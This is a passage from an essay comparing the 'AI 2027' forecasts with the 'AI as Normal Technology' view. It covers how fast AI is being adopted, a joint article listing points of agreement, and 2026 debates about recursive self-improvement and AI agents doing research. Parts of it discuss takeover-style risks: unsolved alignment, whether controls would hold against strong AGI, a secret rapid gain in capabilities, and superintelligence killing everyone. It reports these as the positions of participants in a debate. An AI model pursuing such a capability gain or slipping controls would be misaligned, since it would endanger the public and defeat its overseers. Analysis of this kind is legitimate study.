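Their disagreement about standards of evidence is harder to resolve, because no survey can settle how much proof to require. The Princeton essay says that a probability of catastrophe needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Separately, it calls the danger of AI pursuing disastrous aims speculative, unlike the risk of nuclear war, because the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is.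 Alexander answers that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, by a factor of ten in one published exchange, and that policymakers have to act on judgement in both cases. He recalls early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of Covid cases and others waited for proof that it would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan.

### The argument about adoption

Much of the dispute is nevertheless about things people can count. Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate over how fast AI is spreading "surreal" because the two sides describe even the present differently.

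Doctors are the clearest case. Alexander, a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and says this matches what he sees around him. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The studies either asked different questions or surveyed different doctors, and a careful new survey could probably show which.

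The next step is harder, because the two sides want to count different things. Alexander points to the share of lawyers using AI, which rose from 19% to 79% in a year according to one study. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how long people use it and for what. Their essay says that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Alexander replies that hours can be a misleading measure, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

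Alexander also thinks that the boldest users set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 applications for predicting what will happen to individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime, still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander points out that doctors have taken up chatbots mostly without waiting for their institutions. In his scenario the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies, and "AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its analysis. Figures for the whole economy will therefore not settle the matter for him, and figures on how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies would be more relevant.

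Narayanan and Kapoor say they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think people feel this way because new features reach everybody at once. Someone who was slow to get the internet could give the price of a computer as the reason, but people now have to decide about each use of AI as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think real adoption is slow.

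### Conversations and a joint article

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought they would misunderstand him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations with people who held the opposite view, and by September 2025 they had taken part in eight to ten within a year. In conversation, each side can correct a misunderstanding immediately. Participants are also more willing to ask stupid questions because they know somebody will edit the recording before anyone else hears it.

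In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They failed to find any, which surprised them. Carlini then drafted a joint article, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with him until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Alexander was not among them. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in November 2025 with eleven points of agreement, most of which left something in dispute:

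| Agreed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal a little before then |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Whether a company could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| 3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this says about real jobs |
| 4. In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Whether such flaws will last about ten years or much longer |
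| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on our values | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems | Whether it could later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Companies should accept transparency rules and independent audits | Nothing stated |
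| 9. Governments need experts who can follow the industry | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret, rapid gain in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would produce such a gain |

"Strong AGI" here means AI systems that match the best people at virtually everything people can do, but work faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really accept the term, since they think any such ability belongs to a system together with its surroundings. They used it in the article anyway, as the radar engineers used "voltage" for something that was not quite voltage.

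Each side conceded something. The *AI 2027* authors agreed that until strong AGI arrives, AI will spread gradually, and automating one part of research will leave the rest as a bottleneck. They therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

These concessions are smaller than they may seem. *AI 2027* predicted explosive growth only after AI had automated AI research. Kokotajlo did move his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events since April and improvements to their forecasting model, and did not mention the discussions.

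Because the two groups agree about the near future, events in that period also cannot show which group is right. In the article, they thought AI might match experts on every version of the ARC-AGI puzzles by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the third version under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI had designed. Both groups had expected something like this, so the result gave neither a reason to change its views.

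Later dates are more informative. Take Lifland's median of 2035, which gives strong AGI a 50% chance by then, and suppose that somebody with the Princeton view gives it 5% (an invented figure). The two possible outcomes change the odds between the views by

no strong AGI by 2035: 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 in favour of the Princeton view

strong AGI by 2035: 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 in favour of the *AI 2027* view

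Ten years without strong AGI would be only mild evidence against Lifland's view, while its arrival would nearly refute "AI as Normal Technology". This asymmetry can arise in an ordinary empirical dispute when one side predicts a dramatic event but is unsure of the date.

### Speaking for the other side

In 2024, before debating the economist Robin Hanson, Liron Shapira recorded an episode of his podcast *Doom Debates* making Hanson's case. Shapira thinks AI could well destroy humanity, while Hanson thinks this very unlikely. The episode was good preparation, but it didn't test whether Shapira could pass for a sceptic, because listeners knew who was speaking. The debate was a better check because Hanson could correct him. Shapira kept warning about AI afterwards. *AI 2027* and the Princeton essay would suit a blind test very well, since both groups have published a great deal and have plenty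 of informed followers who could act as judges.

Outsiders have had some trouble restating the Princeton view. In *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described a future that Narayanan had sketched in an interview, where AI would seemingly act as an oracle to which company bosses could hand over most of their big decisions. The contributor thought this sounded like human-level AI and asked how it could be called "normal". But Narayanan has said that companies run by AI would be a dystopia even if the AI were aligned.

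Journalists have also treated the wider argument as a clash of worldviews. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compared the two accounts and suggested that AI is much less knowable than electricity or the internet. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Vox writer Sigal Samuel describes going back and forth between the normal-technology view and a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. She is trained in philosophy and can usually weigh an argument against its rival, but she could not hold both of these views in mind at once. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, which Kuhn had used to illustrate scientific revolutions.

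Her experience is weaker evidence for incommensurability than it seems. She chose the most extreme version of the worried view, and people can find it hard to weigh two long, well-made cases even when the cases are commensurable. After some practice, the joint article's writers managed to state where they differed in shared words.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that mixing the two views risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". But they also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. Derek Thompson (2026) did this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. If his position is consistent, as it seems to be, the parts of each worldview are easier to separate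 than the guide's phrase "tight bundle" suggests.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to reform. They said that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk of cyberattacks and that the transition would not be smooth by default. But they kept their policy position, arguing that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access gains only a little time, and governments would do better to spend the money on defence.

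That month they also examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they counted the experiment among the "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. Six months earlier, the joint article had said that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan did not comment on the discrepancy. Their later claim covers only "certain kinds" of work, so it may not contradict the shared forecast, but that forecast was beginning to look too cautious.

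Their most interesting shift concerns recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide they said that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk Narayanan gave at a machine-learning conference in July, takes the companies' plans for it seriously and says the companies could achieve it in the lab. He thinks it might soon greatly improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed, but that creativity is different because nobody knows how to test it.

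Narayanan did not present this as a change of mind, and it depends partly on what he means by self-improvement. He distinguishes a program that tries out small adjustments to its own design from one that replaces all the world's AI researchers, and he expects something nearer the first. He also denies that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence, because the obstacles to curing cancer, for example, include clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years. In the same talk he reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen dramatically in about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

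Alexander called self-improvement his side's key disagreement with the Princeton authors, who answered that it was not a crux for them. Yet in a footnote to their guide, they admit that they could be wrong about everything, and that this becomes more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. That makes self-improvement a crux for them too, in the ordinary sense of the word.

Narayanan and his colleagues are now collecting evidence on whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. They give agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published, then ask those researchers to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues reported the first two cases in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list their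 August essay on the subject in *At a glance* as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are a very small sample, and Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors could reply that they never expected success by summer 2026. But if later agents start to succeed, Narayanan and Kapoor will find the result hard to dismiss, because they helped to design the test.
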